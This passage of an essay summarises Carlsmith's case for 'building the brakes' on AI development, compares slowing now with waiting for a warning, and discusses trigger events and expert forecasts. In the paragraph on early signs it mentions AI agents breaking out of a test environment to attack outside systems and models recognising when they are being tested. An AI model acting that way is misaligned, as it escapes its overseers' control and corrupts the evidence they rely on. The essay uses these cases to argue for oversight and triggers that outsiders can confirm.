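But waiting also closes off choices. Some patients die before a cure arrives, and a country that lets its rival catch up loses the chance to use its lead for safety later and may never regain that lead. Carlsmith notes that an agreement could in principle preserve everyone's relative position, but he expects that under real agreements democracies may lose some or all of their advantage. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to compare how bad the permanent losses are, of which extinction is usually the worst, rather than an automatic reason to wait.

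### Building the ability to slow down first

Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes", by which he means giving people the option to restrain AI if they get stronger evidence that safety requires it. This could mean keeping records of who owns advanced chips, training inspectors and giving a regulator the legal power to stop a training run. Nobody would have to agree in advance on when to use these powers. Carlsmith thinks the case for having the option is strong, though he accepts that using it could sometimes do more harm than good even when the risk from AI is still considerable.

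His reasoning starts from scenarios in which humanity will die or lose control unless it slows AI development. He says that someone who admits these scenarios are realistic but refuses to prepare for a slowdown is in effect planning to die in them. Political support may also appear suddenly as AI affects more people's lives, but it will be of little use if governments then need years to build an inspection system.

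Even when it is possible to slow AI, there is still a choice between slowing it now and waiting for a warning. Suppose a two-year slowdown is equally likely to cut the risk from 20% to 10% or to achieve nothing. The average reduction is then five percentage points, as in the test case. Suppose also that a warning can occur only if the slowdown would help. The table shows the average gain beyond the break-even, in percentage points of risk.

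| Who counts | Slow now | Slow only after a warning that never fails | How reliable the warning must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including future people | 5.0 | 5.0 | Almost perfect |
| People now alive, present death rate | 3.9 | 4.5 | 88% |
| People now alive, 2.5% death rate | 1.0 | 3.0 | 33% |

Waiting for a warning is the better policy only if the warning appears often enough in the cases where a slowdown would help. The last column shows how often that is. On the total view, delay does so little harm that waiting only adds the risk of missing the warning. Conditional triggers are most useful to people who consider an unnecessary delay very harmful. Supporters of the total view may still accept one, because a slowdown that starts after a warning is better than none.

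A trigger can also lead people who disagree about the risk to support the same policy. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and another at 50%, and both think a certain event is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If the event happens, their estimates should rise to 17% and 91%. If a slowdown removes a quarter of the risk, it becomes worthwhile for people now alive when the risk is about 5.3%, so the first person, who opposed it before the event, should now support it. They need to agree only on how strong the evidence would be, which is easier before anyone knows whether the event will happen.

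A disaster is the easiest trigger to observe, but it may come too late. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event occurs, they put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two gives only about a one-in-six chance of such a warning by 2031.

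Earlier signs would have to come from AI development itself. Governments could agree to slow down if agents again broke out of a test environment and attacked outside systems, or if a safety method that worked on one model failed on the next. Carlsmith's stage-by-stage approach also needs conditions for speeding up again. Developers might continue once outside testers had confirmed the faults were gone, or governments might relax a standard if an unapproved project was about to overtake the approved ones. These triggers would depend less on numbers nobody can check, but models can recognise tests and companies control much of the evidence. Events that outsiders can confirm, such as an attack on another company, would therefore make better triggers than test scores.

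Governments would also need to define the triggers precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as restricting a release because Anthropic had already released both models.
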